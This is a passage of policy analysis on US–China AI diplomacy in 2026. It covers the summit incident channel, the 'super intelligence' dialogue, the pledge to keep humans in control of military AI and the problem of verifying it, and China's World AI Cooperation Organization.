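Inspection does not appear to be on the agenda between the United States and China. Trump and Xi's Washington summit in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what either country would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

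Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods would not let American officials test a Chinese model or see where it runs.

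The incident channel could be a modest start on joint shutdown, because a government that lost control of an AI system could use it to warn the other. But neither government has promised to shut anything down after a warning, or to prove that it has done so. They would first have to agree on which events to report and how quickly, as the United States and Russia did for missile movements under New START.

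Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

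Such a promise would be extremely hard to verify. An inspector who visited a command centre could not tell whether an officer had considered a decision or merely approved what the software recommended. A location cap is far easier to check, but neither government has publicly proposed one. The existing limits on where Chinese companies can use American chips are unilateral. Beijing called the latest "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

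Trump has made mixed statements about rules for AI. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports that he told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but "did not get into definitions". He told Fox News that they planned to work on "reasonable rules", according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. But at the summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. An international inspectorate would almost certainly count as global governance, though mutual inspection by the two governments might not.

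### China's position and its new organisation

In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 杨 and 王 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They also reported that the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship and that Trump named AI as an area for more cooperation. Their report does not mention inspection, limits on hardware or a shared power to halt AI systems.

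China objects less than the United States to international AI governance in principle. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for international cooperation and human control, but it also calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies. China could cite sovereignty to refuse inspectors. It could also argue, based on its opposition to monopolies, that the United States should accept limits first because it has by far the most chips. China has similarly refused to join nuclear talks while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

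In July 2026, China and other governments founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries. The United States is not a founding member.

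The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South (mostly poorer countries). None of these aims involves checking what members hold or run. The organisation might one day collect declarations from its own members, but Washington would be no more likely to admit inspectors based in Shanghai than Beijing would be to admit inspectors from an American-led body.

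The incident channel and the dialogue are probably the better route to any verification between the two rivals. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that officials had scheduled the next for 27 November, but neither government seems to have published results from it by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unfinished business.

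Military talks between the United States and China suggest how slowly such work can go. Their armed forces have had a formal agreement to discuss safety at sea since 1998. When they met in Shanghai in November 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters, they were still trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Progress had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.
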